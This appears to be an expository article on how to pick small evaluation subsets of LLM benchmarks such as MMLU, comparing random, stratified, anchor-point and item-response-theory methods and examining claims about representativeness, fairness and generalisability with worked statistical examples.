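# Representativeness, fairness and generalisability as criteria for choosing items in an LLM evaluation subset

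## Evaluation subsets: how they are chosen, scored and judged

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, each with a rule for scoring the answer. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has about 14,000 items in 57 subjects. A model's result is usually its average score over all items. An evaluation subset is a small set of items that an evaluator runs a model on instead of the full benchmark, usually to estimate that average. Researchers disagree about what makes a good subset. One view is that it should cover rare kinds of item, should not favour particular models, and should work for models that were not used to choose it.

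Benchmarks are cut down to save money. In 2022 a run through HELM, a Stanford suite of 42 test scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926 per commercial model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One run of an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, can cost up to $2,829 on the GAIA benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests commercial models, publishes an index made up of nine evaluations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million output tokens to complete them, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At the list price of $40 per million tokens, the output alone comes to $11,000. Developers also pay for evaluations repeatedly, because they test many intermediate versions of a model during training.

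Evaluation subsets save the most compute on question-and-answer benchmarks, where Hugging Face reports that they can cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the published reductions are only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

### The results table and what to ask of a subset

Selection methods that learn from past results start from a table with one row per model and one column per item. An entry is 1 if the model got the item right, 0 if it got it wrong, and in between if it earned partial credit, which some benchmarks give. The average of a row is that model's full-benchmark score, and the average of a column is the share of models that solved the item, a rough measure of how easy it is.

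Only some models, called source models, have a complete row because someone has already run them on every item. A selection method can use their results. A target model is a new one that the evaluator runs only on the subset. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, split the job into two steps. The evaluator first chooses the items, then estimates a target model's full score from its few answers. The estimate can be a plain average or come from a more sophisticated method. To test a method, researchers take models with complete rows, treat some as targets, hide the targets' results on all but the chosen items, and compare the estimated scores with the true ones.

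How good a subset is depends on the evaluator's purpose. A developer reporting a result on MMLU wants the full-benchmark score. Someone choosing between two models only needs their order, so a subset that overstates both scores by ten points is still adequate. A hospital or law firm may want a profile of strengths, with a separate score for each category. This is much harder with a small subset, since 100 MMLU items spread over 57 subjects average fewer than two per subject. Some subsets are designed for none of these purposes. For example, the Artificial Analysis index includes a 40-question "hard subset" of the CritPt v2 benchmark, and a score on deliberately hard questions does not estimate the full-benchmark score.

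### How far off a random sample is

The simplest subset is a random one, with the plain average as the estimate. If a model answers a share p of the benchmark correctly, the estimate from n random items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with 80% accuracy and a random subset of 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About two in three such subsets give a score within 4 points of the true score, and about one in twenty is off by more than 8. Halving the error takes four times as many items, so an evaluator needs 400 to reduce it to 2 points. For a category with only two items, the same formula gives an error of 28 points, so a category profile based on that few items is nearly useless.

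The formula assumes an infinite benchmark. *Random Is Almost Enough* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version for n items drawn from a benchmark of N, which multiplies the error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). This correction barely changes the error when 100 items are drawn from MMLU's 14,000, but reduces it from 4 points to 2.8 when 100 are drawn from 200.

Evaluators normally run many models on the same sample of items, and the errors in the models' scores are correlated. If the sampled items happen to be easy, nearly every model looks better than it is. Ling and colleagues trace much of the risk of a bad sample to this common shift in scores. The shift grows with the correlation between models' results, which they attribute to shared architectures, overlapping training data and training on other models' output. Testing more models of the same kind does not average it out.

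For ranking, though, the correlation helps, because a shift that all models share doesn't change their order. Suppose two models are each near 80% accuracy, and their right and wrong answers correlate at 0.5. On 100 random items, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4 points, compared with 5.7 if their answers were uncorrelated. An error of 4 points is still too large to rank close models reliably. If the true gap is 2 points, the weaker model will score higher in roughly three out of ten samples.

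### Measuring error: scores and order

Papers in this field mostly report one measure for scores and one or two for order. Five invented models are enough to show how they work:

| Model | Full-benchmark score | Estimate from subset | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 80 | −2 |
| B | 76 | 79 | +3 |
| C | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| D | 64 | 68 | +4 |
| E | 55 | 52 | −3 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, which here is (2 + 3 + 5 + 4 + 3)/5 = 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues call the same quantity the estimation gap. For a random sample it is about 0.8 times the standard error, so 100 random items should give an MAE of around 3.2 points for models at 80% accuracy. Some papers instead use the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. The RMSE here is 3.5 points, higher than the MAE because squaring gives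 large errors more weight.

Spearman's coefficient compares ranks. The subset swaps C and D and leaves the other three models in place, so the rank differences are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares sum to 2, and the coefficient is 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of models. The five models make ten pairs. Nine keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

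A subset can rank models correctly even when its score estimates are wrong. If every estimate is 10 points above the true score, the MAE is 10, but both correlation coefficients equal 1. The reverse can also happen. When five models score within two points of each other, a subset can get their order badly wrong with an MAE below one point. A high rank correlation is also easy to achieve when the test models range from very weak to very strong, so it is little evidence that a subset can separate the top few.

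### Choosing items by clustering past results

Neither random sampling nor stratified sampling, which draws a set number of items from each category, requires source models. Most of the methods that appeared in 2023 and 2024 use source-model results to look for items that represent many others.

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) observed in *Anchor Points* that, for many pairs of items, models that put high probability on the right answer to one item also do so on the other, so running both is largely redundant. Their method measures this correlation for every pair of items across the source models, and needs at least ten such models. A clustering algorithm, K-medoids, then picks the items that together correlate most strongly with all the rest. Each of these anchor points is weighted by the share of the benchmark in its cluster, so if a cluster contains 12% of the items, the target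 model's result on its anchor makes up 12% of the model's score.

The test used six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding datasets, with 10 randomly drawn source models and 77 targets. Averaged over subset sizes from 1 to 30 items, Kendall's tau was 0.61 for weighted anchor points and 0.53 for random items. This is a meaningful gain for subsets small enough to read in full, but it levels off towards 100 items, and Vivek and colleagues warn that in large subsets anchor points can do worse than a random draw. They designed the weighted score to rank models, not to match the models' full-benchmark scores.

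### Item response theory

Clustering on raw results describes each item by as many numbers as there are source models. Item response theory (IRT), the statistical framework behind exams such as the SAT, gets by with a few. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is one half. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises around b. If b = 1 and a = 2, a model with ability 0 has a 12% chance of solving the item and a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance, so a single answer is good evidence of which model gave it. With a = 0.5 the chances are 38% and 62%, and the answer is weak evidence. Software estimates θ, a and b together from the results table because none of them can be observed directly, and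 stable estimates require many source models.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber et al., 2024) fitted such a model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of LLMs on six benchmarks with about 29,000 items in all. It used about 300 of 395 LLMs as sources. Its model gives ability several dimensions, so an item can depend on one skill more than another. The method groups items with similar parameters into 100 clusters per benchmark and keeps the item nearest the centre of each.

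A target model's 100 answers then provide a weighted average, as with anchor points, and an estimate of the model's ability. The formula uses that ability to predict the model's chance of answering each remaining item correctly. The final estimate combines the weighted average with these predictions, giving more weight to the predictions when the IRT model fits well and to the actual answers when the subset is large. On MMLU, with the newest models as targets, the average error was 1.9 points, a clear but not enormous improvement on the roughly 3 points expected from 100 random items.

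Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, doubted that 395 models could support IRT models with up to 15 dimensions, since there are far more parameters to estimate than observations. They collected results for more than 5,000 models on the same six benchmarks and kept ability to a single dimension. Their procedure runs in stages:

1. Drop items that more than 95% of models solve, items on which results hardly vary, and items whose results have no correlation with the total score.
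2. Draw 10,000 random subsets of each benchmark and keep the 350-item one that best predicts full scores.
3. Fit IRT models to those 350 items.
4. Divide the range of ability into bands, and in each band keep the item with the most Fisher information.

Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows down a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it equals a²P(1 − P), so it is highest when the model being tested has an even chance of answering correctly. For the item with a = 2, it is 1 for such a model and 0.07 for a model two units more able, which will almost certainly get the item right. Selecting items band by band keeps some that are informative about weak models and some that are informative about strong ones.

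The method reduced the six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858, including 96 from MMLU. It estimated held-out models' average scores across all six benchmarks with an RMSE of 0.58 points and a Spearman coefficient of 0.998. For MMLU, the RMSE was 1.74 points using only its 96 items and 1.43 points when the predictor also used the answers on the other five benchmarks.

### What the source models cost

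One can also choose by content, with no results table at all. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, have a language model rate the skills each item demands, and cluster the ratings. The main approaches then compare as follows:

| Method | Basis for choosing items | Source models | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Chance | None | |
| Stratified sample | Chance within each category | None | |
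| Anchor Points | Correlation between items across models | At least 10 | Vivek and colleagues |
| tinyBenchmarks | Clusters of IRT parameters | About 300 | Polo and colleagues |
| metabench | Fisher information in each ability band | More than 5,000 | Kipnis and colleagues |
| Scales++ | Skills the item demands | None | Bean and colleagues |

Bean and colleagues write the total number of model calls for scoring m new models as km + ℓN, where k is the size of the subset, N the size of the benchmark and ℓ the number of calls per item that selection requires. With 300 source models on MMLU, selection alone takes 4.2 million calls. An evaluator with no existing results would have to score about 300 new models before using the subset took fewer calls than running the full benchmark each time. Evaluators can avoid the selection calls for popular benchmarks, whose results are already public, but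 not for new or private ones.

### Choosing items or predicting scores?

Later studies have used these methods as baselines and examined how much of their accuracy comes from the choice of items. The metabench results already suggest that the choice may contribute only a little. On MMLU, the 96 selected items gave an RMSE of 1.74 points, compared with 1.91 for the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size with a fitted predictor.

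Zhang and colleagues tested this on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items per target model and targets drawn from the same pool as the sources. Fitting a regression to a random subset cut the MAE by 37% relative to the plain average. The blended estimator from tinyBenchmarks, which uses carefully chosen items, cut it by 30%. This suggests that most of the gain comes from learning how subset answers relate to full scores, and that the choice of items matters less.

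The gain over random sampling can disappear when there are few source models. Ling and colleagues compared methods on 70 benchmarks, giving each method that learns from past results only five source models. On the 44 text benchmarks, averaged over subset sizes from 2% to 50% of the items, plain random sampling had a mean absolute error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.5 for Anchor Points. Five source models is half the minimum that Vivek and colleagues set for Anchor Points and a tiny fraction of the number tinyBenchmarks used, so the comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage. Anchor Points is at a further disadvantage because its score is meant for ranking models.

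The paper's own method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets from a larger random pool and keeps the one on which five "probe" models score closest to their averages over the pool. It reached 2.9 points. The methods that learn from past results improve as source models are added, but BestRand still roughly matched the best of them in a further test with hundreds or thousands of source models.

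## The argument for the three criteria

Cost is only one objection to choosing items by past results. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good subset must be representative, fair and generalisable, and that common ways of choosing items fail at least one of these criteria. The argument does not depend on the method the paper proposes, which runs a single model over the benchmark and picks items that together activate as many of the model's neurons as possible.

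The argument has two premises. One is that benchmarks contain redundant items, so a small part can stand in for the whole. The other is that the small part has to preserve the order of the models and not their scores. Wang and colleagues simply assume the first and argue for the second. The criteria are further conditions on the subset:

| Criterion | Claim | Practice it rejects | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
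| Representativeness | The subset should cover the models' diverse capabilities | Stratified sampling in the benchmark's own proportions | Sparse categories get few items or none |
| Fairness | The choice of items should be uncorrelated with model performance | Choosing the items on which models differ most | It may bias the evaluation |
| Generalisability | The subset should serve new models and datasets | Running every evaluated model on every item first | It saves nothing |

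The reasons vary in strength. The complaint about stratified sampling applies only when the evaluator draws from each category in proportion to its size, and an evaluator who knows the categories could instead draw five items from each. In the introduction, Wang and colleagues treat the complaint about bias as obvious and give no mechanism or measurement for it. Their complaint about running every model first is correct but doesn't apply to the methods they criticise, because tinyBenchmarks and metabench need complete results only for their source models. Wang and colleagues also make a better objection, that relying on past results makes these methods hard to transfer to a new dataset.

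### Scores or rankings?

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting absolute scores. The first is that a score depends on the mix of topics. If a model is especially good at coding and coding makes up 70% of a benchmark, its score will fall on a subset with less coding, even though the model is no worse and the subset may be sound.

The order of models can also change with the share of coding questions. Suppose model A answers 90% of coding questions correctly and 50% of the rest, while model B answers 70% of coding questions correctly and 80% of the rest. A leads by 78% to 73% when coding makes up 70% of the questions, but B leads by 76% to 66% when it makes up 40%. The order is safe only if the models have similar strengths and weaknesses or are far apart overall.

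Survey statisticians also routinely correct for a changed mix by weighting each unit in inverse proportion to its chance of inclusion, a method de Waal and Scholtus (2023) trace to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. In the example, giving the coding results a weight of 70% restores both the original scores and the original order. The method requires every item to have had some chance of selection. Li (2026) points out in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that when a rule excludes some items entirely, no weighting of the remaining items can make up for their absence.

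The second reason is that the difficulty of the chosen items can affect both scores and rankings. Removing the easy questions lowers every score. If a single ability explained all results, as in the simplest IRT models, only sampling noise could change the ranking, because the abler model would have the better chance on every item. In practice, however, one LLM may be better on easy items while another is better on hard ones.

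Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put a limit on the damage. They place items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and prove that

|observed gap − intended gap| ≤ L × W

where the gaps are differences in score between two models. W is the average distance one would have to move items along the scale to turn the actual mix of difficulties into the intended one, and L is the steepest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. If L is 0.5 and W is 0.1, the gap can be off by at most 5 points. Models more than 5 points apart under the intended mix then keep their order, but closer ones may swap.

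Differences in difficulty can also be partly corrected, because an IRT ability estimate takes account of how hard the items were. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) ranked models on MMLU's college chemistry items and on its high school chemistry items. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.44 when based on raw accuracy and 0.90 when based on estimated ability. This supports Wang and colleagues' distrust of raw scores, but rankings by raw score have the same problem.

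The best evidence for preferring rankings to predicted scores comes from agents. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested small task subsets on eight benchmarks, including cases where the new agents used a different scaffold, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average Spearman coefficient for rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across five kinds of test, while R² for predicted scores (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average) fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.54 in the hardest. When the scaffold was new, about one pair of agents in ten was still ranked in the wrong order. Ndzomga also warns against using the recommended protocol for claims about absolute capability. The protocol keeps the tasks that 30–70% of past agents solved, which violates Wang and colleagues' fairness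 criterion because it selects tasks by model results.

Ranking accuracy also depends on how far apart the models are. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a system that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known scores. The predictions put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order when the true gap was at least five points, and 88.0% when it was at least two. Rankings also change for reasons unrelated to the choice of items. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, standardising the evaluation settings moved nine of ten models by three or more places on at least one benchmark.

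Li directly tested how a benchmark's composition affects model rankings, though not with language models. WN18RR is a benchmark for predicting missing links in a network of word meanings, and its makers left out many of the rarer entries. Li put them back as candidate answers and compared six models. One of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and that reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the added entries to match the training frequency of the original ones.

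Rankings are therefore more robust than scores, mainly for models whose performance differs widely. But they don't show how far one model leads another, which some evaluators need to know. Wang and colleagues have shown that scores are sensitive to the choice of items, which is a reason to correct scores rather than dismiss them.

### Two meanings of "representative"

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how writers used the term "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list the six uses they found:

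- praise for the data, with no justification
- the absence of selective forces
- a miniature of the population
- a typical or ideal case
- coverage of the population's variety
- a loose term that the writer goes on to specify

A miniature contains every kind of item in the same proportions as the benchmark. Coverage, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare to Noah's Ark, requires only that every relevant kind is present. Wang and colleagues use "representativeness" to mean coverage, which is also the more common meaning in AI. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced datasets in a track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference and found that 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to miniatures.

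An invented benchmark of 10,000 items shows why one small subset can rarely be both:

| Category | Items in benchmark | Miniature of 60 | Coverage subset of 60 | One model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7,000 | 42 | 20 | 80% |
| Maths | 2,900 | 17 | 20 | 70% |
| Law | 100 | 1 | 20 | 30% |

The model's full-benchmark score is 76.6. The miniature gives about 76 on average, but its single law item gives almost no information about the model's performance in law. The coverage subset shows the weakness in law, but its unweighted average is 60. Weighting the categories by their shares of the full benchmark brings the expected score back to 76.6 but makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 6.9 points, compared with 5.4 for the miniature, because only 20 items now determine the 70% of the score that comes from coding.

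Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found the same trade-off in US census data, though they used samples to train models rather than test them. Models trained on a miniature sample of Californians predicted other Californians' incomes almost as well as models trained on the full data, with a mean squared error of 0.792 compared with 0.791. Models trained on a sample drawn for coverage did worse, at 0.832, but they did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico). The analogy with benchmarks is loose, but it suggests that a miniature is better for estimating a score on this benchmark, and that coverage is more useful when the future mix of questions is unknown.

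Both meanings require someone to name the characteristics that matter. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, explain that a sample cannot be a miniature of its population in every respect, because nobody can check every variable, let alone every combination. A subset with MMLU's exact mix of subjects can still be too easy. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) makes the general point that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another.

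Coverage has the same gap, because twenty items from every subject may all demand the same reasoning skill, and a set that activates many neurons may leave out a subject. Wang and colleagues look for variety in a model's neuron activations because they want to cover capabilities, which benchmark labels may describe badly. Coverage of capabilities is harder to check than coverage of subjects, which can be counted, because there is no agreed list of capabilities.

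Chasalow and Levy also describe a way around the problem. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the criterion of representativeness to the method of sampling and estimation rather than to a particular sample. Under that standard, a lopsided subset is acceptable if the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection and uses it in the estimate. A fixed list of hand-picked or optimised items doesn't meet the standard, even if it looks varied.

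### Three meanings of "fair"

Wang and colleagues ask that the subset be uncorrelated with model performance. Taken literally, this is a stricter demand than they seem to intend. If a subset has k of a benchmark's N items, the covariance between an item's being in the subset and a model's answering it correctly is

(k/N) × (subset average − full-benchmark average)

A subset is uncorrelated with a model's performance only when the model's average score on the subset equals its average on the full benchmark. A subset uncorrelated with every model's performance therefore reproduces every model's full-benchmark score, which Wang and colleagues call unnecessary.

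A more plausible reading is that the selector should not use any model's right and wrong answers, which is performance-independent selection. This rule restricts the procedure but can't guarantee a neutral result. Wang and colleagues checked their method by comparing neuron activation on items the guiding model got right with activation on items it got wrong, and found no significant difference. The check covers only one model's answers, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. When they used Qwen2.5-7B as the guiding model instead, the selection was related to performance even though it didn't use any answers. Some of the selected MMLU items were relatively easy, and the subset scores missed the full scores by 10.9 points on average.

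Fairness could also mean that the subset has the same error for every model. By this definition, a subset that understates every model's score by 10 points is fair, while one that overstates model A by 3 points and understates model B by 3 is unfair, even though its average error is much smaller. This meaning matters most for ranking, and an evaluator can only establish this kind of fairness by measuring the errors.

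Fairness could also mean that no model is scored on a subset built from its own results. Li shows what goes wrong otherwise, using a panel filter that keeps an item when fewer than half of four models solve it. If exactly one of the other three models solves an item, the filter keeps it only if model A fails it. A's results can therefore remove items that A solves but never items that A fails, so they cannot raise A's score on the remaining items.

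Disagreement selection always breaks the rule against using model results. It can easily satisfy the rule against scoring the models used to build the subset, because an evaluator can keep source and target models separate, as the tests of tinyBenchmarks and metabench did. Only testing can show whether it is equally accurate for all target models. Wang and colleagues' objection is decisive only for someone who already accepts the first rule for its own sake.

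### New models, new families, new benchmarks

"Generalisable" also covers several demands. The mildest is that a subset works for new models similar to the source models, since it is useless otherwise. A harder one is that it works for a new model family, which may have been trained on different data and may show a different pattern of mistakes. Bean and colleagues call it a fragile assumption that future models will share the failure patterns of their predecessors. They also worry about private model families, because the selector may not have comparable item-by-item results for them.

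No existing subset can be used for a new benchmark, so the selection method has to carry over instead. The case against methods that learn from past results is strongest here, because a new benchmark has no past results yet. Bean and colleagues call this a cold start. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, metabench needs too many source models to be practical for a new benchmark, but this alone is no evidence that its items work badly for a new model on an old benchmark.

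Wang and colleagues also rely on an assumption about models. They use one model to choose items for all the others, on the hypothesis that many models have similar distributions of capabilities despite differences in architecture and training data. This requires only one model, compared with hundreds for methods that assume models share failure patterns, but the assumption is not obviously safer.

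### When coverage changes the ranking

Coverage can also conflict with preserving the order of models. A second model on the invented benchmark above might score 75% in coding, 70% in maths and 80% in law. The first model leads on the full benchmark by 76.6 to 73.6, but the second leads on the coverage subset by 75 to 60, using plain averages. The subset has the order wrong if the 7,000 coding items reflect how much coding matters to users, but it may be the better test if those items mostly repeat a few exercises.

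Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that some datasets test the same capability repeatedly. They write that a subset chosen for coverage may then distort the original distribution and agree less well with the full-benchmark ranking, and that preserving the ranking in such cases "may no longer be the most appropriate objective". They still use agreement with that ranking as their primary measure of success and leave the search for a better measure to future work.

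## Keeping rare categories in the subset

When a benchmark labels its items, as MMLU does by subject, anyone can check whether a subset includes every category. It is also easy to work out how often a random subset will leave one out. If a category makes up a share q of the benchmark, each random draw has a chance of 1 − q of landing somewhere else. The chance that all k draws do so is

(1 − q)^k

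MMLU's ten smallest subjects, which include medical genetics, have 100 questions each out of 14,042, so q is 0.0071 for each. With k = 100 the formula gives 0.49, so a random subset of 100 items is about as likely to miss medical genetics as to include it. The formula treats the draws as independent, but accounting for sampling without replacement changes the answer by less than a percentage point.

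A random subset needs about 3/q items to keep the chance of missing a category below 5%, where q is the category's share of the benchmark. That is 60 items for a category with a 5% share, 300 for one with a 1% share, and 420 for one of MMLU's smallest subjects.

### How many subjects do 100 items reach?

MMLU's 57 subjects differ greatly in size. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope lists the number of questions in each, including 895 on moral scenarios and 1,534 on professional law. Adding up each subject's chance of inclusion shows that a random subset of 100 questions would cover 41 subjects on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 between draws.

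Wang and colleagues counted 46 MMLU subjects in the tinyBenchmarks subset and 37 in the metabench subset, and they take this as evidence that neither is representative. That evidence looks weaker when the counts are compared with chance. About one random draw in twenty would cover 46 subjects or more, so tinyBenchmarks does better than most draws. The metabench subset has only 96 MMLU items. A random draw of that size would cover 40 subjects on average, and about one in seven would cover 37 or fewer. Neither method uses subject labels to pick items, so one would expect results near chance.

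Wang and colleagues report that their method covers all 57 subjects, but it uses 2,082 items, or 14.8% of the benchmark. A random subset of that size would miss a subject less than once in 100,000 draws, and even 800 random items would cover all 57 about 95% of the time. In their tests, random subsets of 2,082 items also matched the method's average error of 0.94 points. An evaluator who is willing to use the subject labels can cover every subject with 57 items by drawing one from each.

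### What a missing subject costs

Leaving out one small category barely changes the overall score. If the category makes up a fraction q of the benchmark, and a model's accuracy is B in that category and A on the rest, the subset overstates the model's score by q × (A − B) on average. For a model with 30% accuracy in medical genetics and 80% elsewhere, that is 0.36 percentage points. The sampling error of a 100-item subset is about ten times larger.

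But a small subset misses many subjects. On average, the subjects missed by 100 random items contain 17% of MMLU's questions. This doesn't bias random sampling, because different draws miss different subjects, and the usual standard error already allows for it. A published subset, however, has the same gaps for every model. The metabench items always leave out the same 20 subjects, so if a new model is unusually weak in one of them, rerunning it on those items will never reveal the weakness.

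Covering more subjects does not necessarily improve rankings either. Wang and colleagues ranked 17 models using 96 MMLU items. The metabench subset, which covered 37 subjects, had a Spearman coefficient of 0.985, compared with 0.971 for Wang and colleagues' method and 0.955 for random items. This result comes from one benchmark whose subjects all use the same multiple-choice format, so a model that does well in one subject probably does well in most. Still, the result suggests that the best reason to keep rare categories is interest in the categories themselves.

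### Proportional quotas and the rounding problem

Stratified sampling draws a set number of items from each category, or stratum. In the proportional version, a category with N_h of the benchmark's N items gets a quota of

n_h = k × N_h/N

These quotas are rarely whole numbers. In a 100-item subset of MMLU, medical genetics has a quota of 0.71 items and professional law has 10.9. Rounding every quota down selects only 68 items and leaves 20 subjects with none. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives every subject at least one item, but the total comes to 103.

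The evaluator can use a method for allocating parliamentary seats by vote share, which is to round every quota down and then give the 32 leftover items to the subjects with the largest fractions. This gives every MMLU subject at least one item, so the complaint by Wang and colleagues that proportional sampling can miss sparse categories entirely does not hold for MMLU at 100 items. Proportional sampling can still miss categories when the subset is smaller or the categories are rarer. With 60 items, medical genetics is due only 0.43 of an item, and rounding to the nearest whole number leaves 16 subjects with no items.

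A minimum quota keeps rare categories in the subset. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), a paper on estimating accuracy when an automated judge makes mistakes, includes a procedure that converts proportional shares to whole numbers while giving every category at least a set minimum. The budget limits how high the minimum can be, since even two items for each of MMLU's 57 subjects add up to 114.

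Equal allocation goes further and ignores category size. Polo and colleagues use this version as a baseline in tinyBenchmarks. They require that the item counts for any two subjects differ by at most one, so with 100 items, 43 subjects get two and 14 get one. They credit the approach to Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. Wang and colleagues cite the same paper for stratified sampling, but they criticise the proportional version.

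MMLU-Redux, a revised edition of MMLU, uses equal allocation. EvalScope's *mmlu redux* page lists 5,700 items, 100 from each subject. A strictly equal allocation on MMLU cannot be larger, because the smallest subjects have only 100 questions.

Beyond that point the evaluator needs a rule for categories that run out of items. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) uses water-filling, which takes no more items from a category than it contains and shares the shortfall among categories with items left. Suppose an evaluator wants 300 items from three categories that contain 20, 100 and 1,000. An equal split would take 100 from each, but the smallest category has only 20. The middle category has none left after its 100, so the missing 80 come from the largest, which supplies 180 in total.

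### Weighting the answers

An evaluator who oversamples a rare category needs to weight items by category to recover the full-benchmark score. Each item drawn from category h gets a weight of N_h/n_h, where N_h is the number of items the category has in the benchmark and n_h is the number in the subset. This weight is the number of benchmark items that each drawn item represents.

A benchmark of 10,000 items might have 9,500 in a common category and 500 in a rare one. If a model answers 80% of the common items and 40% of the rare ones correctly, its full-benchmark score is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 78%. If an evaluator draws 50 items from each category, the model will on average get 40 of the common items and 20 of the rare ones right, for a raw score of 60%.

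Each common item stands for 9,500/50 = 190 benchmark items, and each rare one for 500/50 = 10. The weighted score is

(190 × 40 + 10 × 20)/10,000 = 78%

The overall estimate is less precise, because half of the items now cover only 5% of the benchmark. The standard error of a weighted score is the square root of the sum, over categories, of

(N_h/N)² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

where p_h is the model's accuracy in the category. Three ways of dividing 100 items compare as follows:

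| Allocation | Common items | Rare items | Raw score | Weighted score | Standard error, overall | Standard error, rare category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 95 | 5 | 78% | 78% | 4.0 points | 22 points |
| By square root of category size | 81 | 19 | 72% | 78% | 4.3 points | 11 points |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 60% | 78% | 5.4 points | 7 points |

With proportional allocation, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the rare category. Equal allocation cuts the error in that category by two thirds but raises the overall error by a third. The square-root rule seems the best compromise, because it halves the error in the rare category and adds only 0.3 points to the overall error.

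Weights also depend on how the evaluator defines the full-benchmark score. For MMLU, it can be the average over all 14,042 questions or the average of the 57 subject accuracies, so two evaluators can run the same model on the same items, weight them correctly, and report different scores. Polo and colleagues average the subject accuracies in their experiments. Medical genetics then counts for 1.8% of the score instead of 0.7%, and professional law for 1.8% instead of 10.9%. Under this definition, a subset with the same number of items from every subject needs no weights.

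### How much does stratification help?

In theory, proportional stratification never does worse than random sampling, apart from small rounding effects. It prevents a sample from having, by chance, too many items from an easy category or too few from a hard one. In the example above, differences between the two categories account for only 4% of the variation in the model's results, so stratifying only reduces the standard error from 4.1 to 4.0 points. The rest of the variation is within categories, where the model gets some items right and others wrong.

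Gains are large only when the categories separate items a model will get right from items it will get wrong. In 2024, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tested this in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* by estimating how accurately CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classifies images. They grouped the images into ten strata. Some strata were based on image content and others on a prediction of whether CLIP would classify each image correctly. Prediction-based strata generally gave better estimates, especially when the predictions came from a larger and more accurate model.

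The benefit of stratification varied widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it helped about as much as labelling ten times as many images. It helped about as much as labelling five times as many on a dataset of car models, and gave no benefit on frames from a simulated 3D world.

These results only partly carry over to language models. Fogliato and colleagues assume that running the model is cheap and labelling images is expensive, so they can look at the model's confidence on every image before choosing which to label. On a typical LLM benchmark, the answers are already known and the expense is in running the model. Getting the target model's confidence on every item would require running it on every item, so an evaluator has to rely on predictions from other models.

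Subject labels are a weaker guide to whether a model will succeed. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues needed more than 400 items stratified by subject to match the accuracy their own method reached with 100. For a model with 60% accuracy, the formula for simple random sampling gives an average error of about 2 points with 400 items, roughly the same as their method's error. Stratifying by subject therefore seems to have gained them very little. Stratification also did not help DISCO, which keeps the items on which models disagree.

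Perlitz and colleagues give a different reason to keep every category. They used the results of 37 models on HELM, whose 16 core scenarios cover tasks such as question answering and summarisation. To see how much the results depended on the designers' choice of scenarios, they resampled the scenarios 1,000 times with replacement. The models' ranking changed considerably. It changed much less when they resampled the items within scenarios, and a tenth of the items per scenario gave nearly the same ranking as the full benchmark. They conclude that evaluators should save money by using fewer items from every dataset, and they call the common practice of dropping whole datasets ill-advised.

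This seems to conflict with the good ranking from metabench's 37 MMLU subjects. The difference is probably that HELM's scenarios vary much more than MMLU's subjects do. A model can be good at answering questions and poor at summarising, and a subset without summarisation would hide that weakness. The models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, but this reasoning doesn't depend on how strong the models are.

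### Newer tests and better quotas

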